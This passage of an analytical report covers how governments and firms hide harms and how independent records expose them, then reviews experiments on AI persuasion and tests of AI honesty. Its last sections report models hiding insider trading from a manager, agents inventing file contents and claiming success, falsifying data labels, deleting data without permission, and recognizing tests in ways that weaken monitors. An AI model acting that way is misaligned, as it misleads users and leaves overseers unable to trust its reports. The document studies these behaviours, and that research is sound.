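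| What got out | Jones's report in 1933, and the census files half a century later | Reports in the Calcutta papers, then the photographs |
| Where the chain still broke | Belief | Pressure and response |

The Bengal famine became visible partly because its victims walked into a city full of reporters. There is nothing for a newspaper to photograph when a well is slowly contaminated. The Soviet case is the closer parallel for that kind of harm, because the decisive evidence was a population total compiled by people who worked for the officials it embarrassed.

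### The cases nobody knows about

Historians can study the famines in China, the Soviet Union and Bengal only because concealment eventually failed. A famine that was concealed completely might even enter the record as good news. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, recalls that in 1969 Dwight Perkins, an eminent Harvard specialist on China, concluded that the country had averted famine after three poor harvests thanks to rationing and railways, and others agreed. Reports of famine had circulated in Taiwan and the West in 1960–61, but few people fully believed them until China released new population data in the early 1980s. Without those data, scholars comparing political systems might still list China as a dictatorship that had prevented a famine.

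The sample is skewed in the other direction too, because histories rarely cover a local official whose lie the press exposes within a week. Three famous famines therefore can't show how often concealment works, but they can refute claims that something is impossible. For example, Marchenko thought nobody could safely falsify a national census, and the 1939 census proves him wrong.

Known cases are an even worse guide to how long concealment lasts. Suppose governments hide 100 disasters, and each secret has a 5 percent chance of coming out in any given year. After twenty years, historians would know of about 64 of them. A historian who had only these cases might conclude that such secrets last about nine years on average, when the true average is twenty.

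## Checks against records the reporter does not control

Historians learned the result of the 1937 Soviet census about half a century later, from the archives of the office that had suppressed it. Checking a report sooner requires a second measurement, outside the reporter's control, of the same thing. Researchers with such measurements have caught governments overstating growth and understating deaths, and a carmaker that had built its engines to conceal how much they polluted.

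### Economic growth seen from space

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (Martinez, 2022) used satellite records of night-time lights to estimate how much autocracies exaggerate their growth. A finance ministry can't change how bright its country looks from orbit as easily as it can change a figure in a table.

His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For each country and year, he had official GDP, average brightness at night, and a political freedom rating from Freedom House, an American organization. He then used a regression, which finds the line that best fits many observations, to estimate the percentage by which reported GDP rises when a country's lights grow 1 percent brighter. He allowed that percentage to differ between free and unfree countries.

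Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate their GDP growth by about 35 percent. For example, if 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies and 4.05 percent more in autocracies, and the same extra light reflects the same extra production everywhere, the autocracies are multiplying their true growth by 4.05 ÷ 3, or 1.35. The 3 percent is illustrative, but the ratio matches the estimate. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of an autocracy that reports true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. After 21 years, its economy would look about 15 percent larger than it was.

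Martinez used democracies as the baseline, so the 35 percent figure is only the difference between autocracies and democracies. Ho Fai Chan and his co-authors, also using night lights, found that democracies overstate growth too. If so, autocracies overstate it by more than 35 percent. Among democracies, an overstatement of around 1 percent was associated with a later rise of about 0.5 percent in voters' support for the government.

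The same amount of light might also reflect different amounts of production. An autocracy might, for example, have more heavy industry or have connected its villages to the grid later. The gap remained after Martinez controlled for many such differences. It was wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid and no longer benefited from looking poor. A country's industries don't change because an election is near, so this pattern is the best evidence that governments are adjusting the figures. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates*, the gap appeared only in parts of GDP that outsiders rarely verify. That draft put the overstatement at 15 to 30 percent in the most authoritarian countries, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

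The satellites have faults as well. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, argue that economists have misunderstood how coarse the older pictures are. Each reading covers about 25 square kilometres, compared with about half a square kilometre for newer satellites. In one of their examples, the link between lights and children's weight looked 1.5 times as strong in the older pictures as in the newer ones. Blurring matters less for a national average, since most of the misplaced light stays inside the country, but it could still bias Martinez's result if it affected autocracies more than democracies.

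An average for all autocracies also cannot show that any one of them misreports its growth. In 2015 many observers thought China's economy was in steep decline, while official growth slipped only from 7.2 to 6.8 percent. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, describes how researchers used night lights to test the official figures. In *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018) used the lights to weight several Chinese indicators. They found no sign of a sharp contraction, and their results suggested that growth was higher than the government reported.

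### Counting the dead without asking why they died

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a country's reported death toll depended on how many people it tested and which deaths it chose to count, but its count of deaths from all causes did not. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the number expected from past years. If a country normally records 1,000 deaths a week and one week records 1,300, it has 300 excess deaths. If it reports 100 Covid deaths that week, the ratio of excess deaths to reported Covid deaths is 3.

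Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected weekly, monthly or quarterly death totals from 103 countries and territories. In an earlier version covering 89 countries, *The World Mortality Dataset*, excess deaths were more than 1.5 times reported Covid deaths. To check their method, they compared deaths in early 2020, before the outbreak, with the level expected from 2015–2019 totals, which officials had compiled before anyone had a reason to hide a pandemic. The two matched in every country.

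A ratio of excess deaths to reported Covid deaths above 1 doesn't prove dishonesty, because a country with few tests will miss many Covid deaths. Excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent deaths from other infections. Deaths in Australia and New Zealand fell below the normal level. But Karlinsky and Kobak found a ratio of around 100 in Tajikistan, which a shortage of tests can hardly explain.

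The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that India had 4.7 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, about 10 times the roughly 480,000 Covid deaths it had reported. India had not released a complete national death register for 2020 and 2021, so the estimate relied on registrations from some of its states, and the government rejected the method. Withholding a register forces others to rely on an estimate, which a government can dispute for years, though it doesn't make the official toll more believable. It can also keep a country out of the comparison altogether. The countries missing from Karlinsky and Kobak's data may include some with the highest ratios of excess to reported deaths.

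### Engines that behaved during the test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and kept the exhaust clean only during them. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

The engineers who exposed the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. In November 2012 it asked for bids to test American models, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the project at West Virginia University. Between March and May 2013 the university's team tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in a laboratory and on the road with portable equipment, including on a drive from San Diego to Seattle.

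On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times that level, according to the university's own figures in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* gives a range of 15 to 40 times for both cars. Fortune (2015) reported that similar cars passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory.

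The team delivered its report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, and its engineers admitted using a defeat device in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests. The measurements had alerted regulators to the problem, but the engineers admitted the cause only after regulators made clear that they would not approve the company's next diesel models without an explanation.

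Volkswagen's emissions software is the nearest engineered precedent for a machine that hides its own harm, although people wrote the software and the car had no intent. The laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, its instruments worked, and it measured real exhaust. Gujarat's auditors had written down false readings, but this laboratory's readings were true, because the car really was clean on the test bench. A second honest laboratory running the same procedure would have confirmed them. A measurement under conditions the software did not treat as a test exposed it.

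The detection was easy for two reasons. All the cars ran similar software, so testing two of them cast suspicion on half a million. The gap was also very large. If the software had let the cars emit only 20 percent too much, nobody could have detected it in two cars whose readings varied by a factor of two or more between stretches of road.

Exposing the cheating did not end the pollution either. ICCT (2025) estimates, from measurements on city streets, that 16 million vehicles in Europe and the United Kingdom still have emissions that suggest a prohibited defeat device. Emissions are weaker evidence of a defeat device than an engineer's confession, but most European diesels built before 2018, when Europe began requiring tests on the road, still emit high levels of nitrogen oxides despite the recalls.

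### When the owner closes the record

Stopping a measurement is often simpler than falsifying it. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), by the famine scholar Alex de Waal, argues that almost everywhere famine warning systems try to operate, the authorities try to block them or manipulate their data. De Waal also compared the foundation's list of famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression, and found that very few famines struck countries that scored above their region's average. Most of the exceptions were in collapsed states or hit a minority that the authorities were targeting.

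De Waal considers the link between censorship and famine confirmed, but his charts can't separate the effect of censorship from that of war, which both causes famine and silences reporters. The charts may also understate the link, because they omit well-hidden famines.

In 2025 the United States, a democracy with some of the world's best statistics, dismissed a chief statistician and stopped two measurements. The three cases damaged different parts of the chain.

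In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a report showed slow job growth and large downward revisions for earlier months. He accused her of manipulating the report but gave no evidence (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. The dismissal did not itself change any figure, but it showed every later commissioner that weak numbers can get them fired. That gives readers a reason to doubt strong numbers, even if the new commissioner is scrupulous. Readers can check the figures against the payroll records that employers also file with the states for unemployment insurance.

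**Hunger.** In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture cancelled its household food security survey, which had measured for 30 years whether families could afford enough food. It called the survey "redundant, costly, and politicized" (Harvest Public Media, *Hunger rose slightly in the U.S., a new report shows*, 2026). The last report, dated 31 December 2025 (WUSF, *USDA released its annual food security report*, 2026), found that 13.7 percent of households had struggled to get enough food in 2024, up from 13.5 percent.

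Two months before the cancellation, Trump had signed a law that cut food stamps. By July 2026, 4.7 million people, about 11 percent of recipients, had lost them, according to *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder* (Douglas, 2026). Whatever the reason for cancelling it, the survey ended just as it would have begun to show the law's effect. Cost is a weak reason, since the survey's questions cost the government about $1.3 million a year, according to Elaine Waxman of the Urban Institute, a Washington research group, in *Easy to say it doesn't exist* (Paul, 2026). She also understood that the department had stopped paying for similar questions in other national surveys, which would remove the nearest substitutes. In late September 2026, the Christian anti-hunger group Bread for the World was still asking the government to restore the data, in *The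 Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026).

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the American government, combines crop reports, market prices and satellite images to predict food crises up to nine months ahead. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that a freeze on foreign aid stopped it for six months in early 2025. It resumed, but it has published nothing on Gaza since the autumn of 2025, and its August 2026 outlook left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, where the United States had cut aid. The State Department replied that coverage has always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised on 31 August that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

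A record can be independent of one government but controlled by another. For decades FEWS NET was an outside record of hunger in Somalia, because Somali officials couldn't edit it. But the American government controlled it, so it was no longer an independent record when American cuts may have been worsening that hunger. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior American aid official, told NPR that further reports would be "documenting the damage of their own decisions".

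Konyndyk noticed the gap on a flight to Somalia in early August, when he opened the network's map and saw a gray outline instead of the country's colours. A map has a place for every country, so a missing report leaves a visible blank, as an empty line on the water company's standard form would. Other hunger data, including the UN's, have gaps in some of the same places. Mediafax's *Avertisment ONU*, a Romanian account of a UN hunger outlook, reports that the UN had no recent assessment for the parts of Yemen under the Houthi movement. The last national projection, which ran until February, was that 18.3 million people, more than half the population, would be in a food crisis or worse.

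### What the working checks had in common

| Record | What it captures | Who keeps it | Earlier data to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights | Light that reaches a satellite | US Defense Department | Yearly averages from 1992 |
| Deaths from all causes | Entries in death registers | The state that reports the Covid toll, often through another office | 2015–2019 |
| Emissions on the road | Exhaust gas | A university, for a research group | None, but a legal limit and laboratory results |
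| US food security survey | Households' answers | The government that cut food stamps | 30 annual reports |
| FEWS NET | Crop reports, prices, satellite images | A programme the US government pays for | About 40 years of monitoring |

The three checks that exposed false or incomplete figures began with a physical event, such as a lit street, a death or exhaust emissions, that left a trace whether or not anyone wanted it to. It mattered as much that someone other than the reporter kept the record. The food security survey had a long history and a standard method, but a single department could end it. Death registers also belong to the state, yet they exposed under-reporting because offices keep them for burials, pensions and inheritance, and a government that stopped registering deaths would quickly face objections from people who need those records.

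Volkswagen's case shows that a check can work without earlier data if the law already sets a limit to compare against. Slow harm often has no such limit, so people can see the change only by comparing it with earlier data. A university that starts sampling a town's wells tomorrow can't sample the water from eight years ago. The most lasting damage from ending the American hunger survey is therefore the missing years, since a later government could restore the survey but couldn't go back and collect the answers for 2025.

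### If AI also processes the outside record

Suppose a government buys an AI system that estimates economic growth from satellite pictures. The obvious data to train it on are the official growth figures for past years. If the ministry has always overstated growth by 35 percent, the system will learn to report 2 percent actual growth as 2.7 percent, and its estimate will agree with the ministry's next announcement. Martinez avoided this problem by using countries where governments find it harder to cheat as his benchmark. An AI system could do the same, but its users would have to know which figures it had learned from.

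Volkswagen's software could respond only to test conditions that its engineers had anticipated. An AI system that ran a factory, and also scheduled inspectors' visits or handled the data from their instruments, might infer that a measurement was happening from signs that no engineer had anticipated. Inspectors would then need to make visits and use equipment that the system couldn't predict, and someone other than the system would have to process the readings.

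Hunger maps could fail in ways that are harder to notice. A system asked to produce a complete map could estimate Somalia from last year's pattern and colour it in. The estimate might be fairly good, but Konyndyk would have landed without knowing that nobody had reported on the country since early summer. The map would need to label every estimate, and a chatbot that answered from the map would need to include those labels in its answers.

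The death count is the most robust of these checks, because adding up deaths takes no judgement and anyone with the register can repeat it. It fails only if the AI system also decides which deaths enter the register. Even then, a clerk could detect a large omission by drawing a small random sample of paper death certificates and looking for each one in the register. If the system drops 5 percent of deaths, the chance that at least one of 100 certificates is missing from the register is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If the system drops only 1 percent, the chance falls to 63 percent, and the clerk would need about 300 certificates to reach 95 percent. The sample has to come from the paper certificates, because the system's own list would contain none of the missing deaths.

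## Experiments on people who get their information from AI

A clerk will compare paper death certificates with the register only if something has made her doubt the register. The economists' models assume that readers have these doubts and correct for them. Over the past decade, researchers have given people slanted search results, summaries and chatbots, usually without mentioning the slant, and measured what they believed afterwards.

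### Search rankings and writing assistants

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, ran five experiments in which 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. For some voters, the researchers put pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results. This shifted voting preferences by 20 percent or more, and the researchers could disguise the ordering so that voters showed no sign of noticing it.

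In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and co-authors asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The posts written with an assistant leaned toward the side it favored, and so did the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. The study measured opinions only right after the writing task, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

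### How far a slanted AI moves opinions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to play a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then proposed another. Some chatbots leaned liberal, some leaned conservative and some were neutral. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. All four shifts differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

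The liberal and conservative chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, including repetition and appeals to authority, but framed their arguments differently. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about a more equal society. In a second task, participants asked a chatbot about obscure topics such as covenant marriage. About 81 percent of them began by asking what the topic was, which left the chatbot to choose which facts to emphasize.

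AI summaries can influence people who never talk to the AI. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. People who saw a summary had attitudes closer to it than people who saw none, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Summaries that stressed benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI more. Most people know little about a harm that is only just becoming measurable, so they may be especially easy to reassure about it.

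In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, most of which argued for a position on a political issue. The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved agreement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

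Tailoring the arguments to each person added only 0.4 points, which somewhat eases the worry that a system could exploit what it has inferred about each reader. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailored arguments, and a mediator could also use what it knows about people to decide whom to leave uninformed.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On ten British policy questions, AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, canvassers by 5.9 and debaters by 4.6. AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed,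 which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Five to ten months after the policy conversations in the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

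These studies suggest that one conversation rarely changes someone's politics for good. They are less reassuring about an AI that people consult every day, because none of them tested whether repeated conversations keep an effect alive. An AI may also mislead people by omission without persuading them of anything. A resident who has always thought the water was safe will keep thinking so if her summary leaves out the chemical, and since her opinion never changed, there is no change to fade.

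### Whether people notice the slant

The closest experiment to testing a mediator with a stake in the outcome is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards they asked shoppers whether anything had steered them and, if so, towards which books. The last column shows what share of the books a shopper named were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

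| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

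Position alone had little effect, unlike in Epstein and Robertson's study. Shoppers could compare books by their descriptions, whereas undecided voters may have had little information beyond the pages they read first. Active promotion had a much larger effect, which was similar for all five AI models the researchers tried.

Only 22 percent of people who used the promoting chatbot said they had noticed any steering, and 15 percent did when it was instructed to hide it. Of those who noticed, 80 percent in the first group and 68 percent in the second could name the right books. So the main problem was that people didn't think to be suspicious. Hiding the promotion also made it less effective, cutting the share who chose a sponsored book from 61 to 41 percent.

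If the residents of the town with contaminated wells were like these shoppers, about 22 in 100 would suspect their chatbot, well short of the 40 protesters needed to move the council. The number could be lower, because the shoppers' chatbot had to praise particular books, while the town's chatbot would only have to leave something out. It could be higher, because people might be more careful about their drinking water than about a free book.

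Fisher and colleagues found more suspicion. When asked, 54 percent of the people who had used a biased chatbot said it was biased. But the question may have prompted the thought, and random guessing between yes and no would have produced about 50 percent. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have said the same about the neutral chatbot.

People also have trouble noticing when an AI tells them something false. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

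Being misled can even increase trust. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a chatbot. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for the theory or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The people who heard arguments for the theory rated them as stronger, and trusted AI more afterward, than the other group did. Both groups thought the chatbot about equally unbiased. This resembles the yes-man problem, since the participants already half believed the theory and the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them.

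### Warnings, labels and knowledge of AI

Shoppers who saw the warning and the labels were twice as good at identifying the sponsored books, but 55.5 percent of them still chose one. The drop from 61.2 percent was too small to be statistically significant. Some may have reasonably decided that a sponsored book could still be good, but many didn't use the information they had.

Telling shoppers the truth afterwards also made little difference. They could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a chatbot that promoted those books.

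In the budget experiment, mayors who recognized the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias. Still, the result fits the models, in which a reader can know that a report is slanted without knowing how far to correct it. People who said they knew more about AI than average were less affected in a few comparisons, but this too is only a correlation.

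Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding links and references to AI search results increased people's trust in the results, even when the references were wrong or invented.

Giving people more than a general reason to be wary looks more promising, at least for tasks with a correct answer. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which showing people how confident a model was helped them decide when to trust its housing estimates. In another, explanations combined with guided reflection reduced people's over-reliance on AI and made their predictions about diabetes more accurate.

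### Whether a second source undoes the effect

Wang and colleagues tested this with Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They showed 278 people four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first rated each product from the seller's description, then rated it again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers had rewritten the summaries to present the same features as either good or bad, so a summary could contradict the reviews.

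When the reviews and the summary disagreed, reading the reviews changed people's attitudes 77 percent of the time, and reading the summary changed them 54 percent. Only the reviews could replace a first impression. People said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

This suggests that reading a few raw comments as a second source could undo the effect of a slanted summary. But the researchers showed people the reviews, so nobody had to look for them. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. A resident who reads a reassuring summary of the town's water tests may never open the results themselves.

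Bad news also had more effect than good news. The researchers estimated that a negative summary, when read first, lowered people's attitude toward the product by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, while a positive one raised it by only 0.3. People already liked the product after reading the seller's description, which may explain most of this gap. Residents who assume their water is clean are in a similar position, so a company would gain little by praising the water and a lot by keeping one bad result out of the summary.

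Costello and colleagues found that a correction can work even better than a second opinion. After the experiment, they told the misled group that the chatbot had deceived them, and a second GPT-4o conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. The same kind of model had misled people and corrected them, so what mattered was who had instructed it. But the researchers already knew that the first conversation was false, and they arranged the second. In the town, somebody would first have to find out that the summary was wrong.

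A second source can also fail to create shared belief. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Govers and others in which AI summaries of social media discussions made polarized threads look balanced. If a summary can mislead readers about what other people think, a resident who is worried about the water could conclude that few of her neighbours are worried too.

### Where AI improved people's judgement

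Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people who believed conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4, which argued against them. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average compared with that of people who talked about something else, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. Many researchers had thought such beliefs barely respond to evidence, so the result strongly suggests that an AI can correct people when instructed to tell the truth. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, later studied theories that are still developing.

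In the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracies, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points, but by only 4.6 points when it was instructed to use only accurate arguments. With that instruction, it was still about as good at lowering belief. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the chatbot that argued against conspiracies improved what they wrote, while the one that argued for them had little effect.

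Automated fact-checking rated 91 percent of the participants' theories as false, but only 6 percent of the truthful chatbot's claims in favour of them. Those few false claims may explain part of the remaining 4.6-point effect, but the chatbot could apparently also make a false theory more believable by choosing which true things to mention. A rule against false statements wouldn't have helped the town either, since every line in the company's table of forty substances was correct.

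AI can also save people time or teach them things. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and others, 2026) reports its result in its title. In two randomized experiments described in *The Rise of AI Search*, AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. When the AI was right, people's answers were about as accurate as with ordinary search.

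*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a field experiment on *The Washington Post*'s website in late 2024. The newspaper showed 10,922 readers an AI answer above their search results, citing up to five of its articles, and showed 26,639 others only the results. According to the subtitle, AI search made collective attention more diverse and raised "shared information consumption". That would help people form the shared belief that protest needs. However, the mediator here was a newspaper, which gains when people find its reporting.

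*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries were less partisan, angry and fearful than the original articles. It did not test readers. Calmer news may help people think clearly, but it could also make them less likely to act on a harm that deserves some alarm.

### The experiment that is missing

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether people come to believe or choose something that an AI promotes. None tests whether people notice a slow harm when the AI informing them benefits from not reporting it. The shoppers' chatbot had a stake in which books they chose, but a suspicious shopper could look back over the conversation and see which ones it kept praising, whereas rereading a conversation would not reveal a harm that the AI left out.

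The experiments also differ from ordinary life in other ways. Researchers paid most of the participants, who usually spent a few minutes on a single task. Someone who knows she is in a study may be more alert than a person glancing at her phone, or may assume that the researchers wouldn't mislead her. Most of the political questions were about issues that people could already have opinions on, such as British government policy, while a slow harm in its early stages may not yet be a public issue.

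Researchers could test this directly by having participants play residents of a fictional town who receive an AI summary of its water tests every month for a year, with a link to the full file. One group's summaries would leave out a chemical that was slowly rising. A second group would get the same summaries with a warning that the water company had written them. The researchers would count how many people in each group opened the file and reported the problem. If the warning raised the share who did so from 5 to 10 percent, about 440 people per group would give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than the 76,977 people in the 2025 persuasion study, but the researchers would have to keep participants reading the summaries for a year.

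## Tests of how AI models report harm

Since few people notice when an AI leaves something out of a report, it matters a lot how often AI models do this. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly than they can test a government, because they can put it in a simulated job, let something go wrong, and compare its account with a complete log of events. They can also repeat the same scene thousands of times.

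In an early test, GPT-4 played a stock trader. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described it in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). GPT-4 was under pressure to improve its firm's results when it received an insider tip about a profitable trade. It knew that management disapproved of trading on such tips, but it made the trade anyway and consistently hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. Nobody had told it to break the rules or lie. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mostly useful as a baseline for newer models.

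### How models describe their own work

Many newer tests use agents, AI models that can use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a test of 11 widely used agents on simple jobs, such as finding, reading or writing files, under conditions that could make a step fail. In one job a download failed. Instead of reporting the failure, dishonest agents made up the file's contents, saved them, and told the user that the download had worked. All 11 agents misled users in this way on some tasks, though nobody had attacked them or asked them to deceive. An invented file does more damage than a false statement alone, because a user who looks for the file will find one.

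*DecepEval* (2026) adds tests of problem solving and of long tasks. It counts a report as deceptive only if the agent misrepresents the situation in pursuit of its objective, so honest mistakes don't count. It also varies the agent's environment to see what encourages deception. In one variation, a computer system checks that all attachments are present but accepts the agent's unverified statement that it has reviewed them. American water suppliers face a similar check when they certify to the state that they sent out their yearly report.

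OpenAI's tests suggest that newer models misreport their work less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One test uses coding tasks that OpenAI picked because they tend to prompt false claims, such as a model saying it checked something when it didn't. Sol misled users four times as often as Astra. Another test gives the model a task that needs a web search but no working search tool, and the model fails if its final answer doesn't admit this. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. These ratios show an improvement but not the actual rates, since a fourfold gap could mean 40 percent against 10 or 0.4 percent against 0.1. OpenAI also ran the tests without the standing instructions that discourage false claims in its own products, so ordinary users may see fewer false claims than the tests found.

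For a more realistic comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final response. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at level 3 or above, for actions such as deleting data without permission. Milder flags appeared in 13.6 percent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 percent of Sol's. According to OpenAI, typical mild cases include overstating confidence and exaggerating success.

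Not all the mild flags concern reports, but they could matter more than the 34 serious ones to people who rely on reports. A manager can correct one exaggerated report, but small exaggerations of success across a thousand reports add up, as they did in China's harvest claims.

Apollo Research ran the closest successor to the trading test on Astra before its release. Astra had to label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI systems. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When someone followed up, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, much as GPT-4 had misled its manager.

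Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. Astra never falsified data in these trials, though at its earlier rate it would have done so about 34 times. A model may therefore report more honestly when told who would suffer from a false report, but the people who write its instructions can only warn it about harms they know of.

### Developers who grade their own products

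OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders test their models before release, but most of the published results come from the companies themselves, which sell the models they are testing. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. OpenAI then published Apollo's findings in its own document.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the system card, does include bad news. One of its seven main points is that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. The Codex monitor judged misbehaviour by reading that reasoning, so part of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could reflect less evidence in the reasoning rather than less misbehaviour.

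The overview doesn't mention that Astra often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. The full system card does, and it includes Apollo's opinion that the low rates of misbehaviour are therefore not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Someone who read only the overview would read that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but not why outside testers were reluctant to draw that conclusion. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the overview short, and the overview links to the full card.

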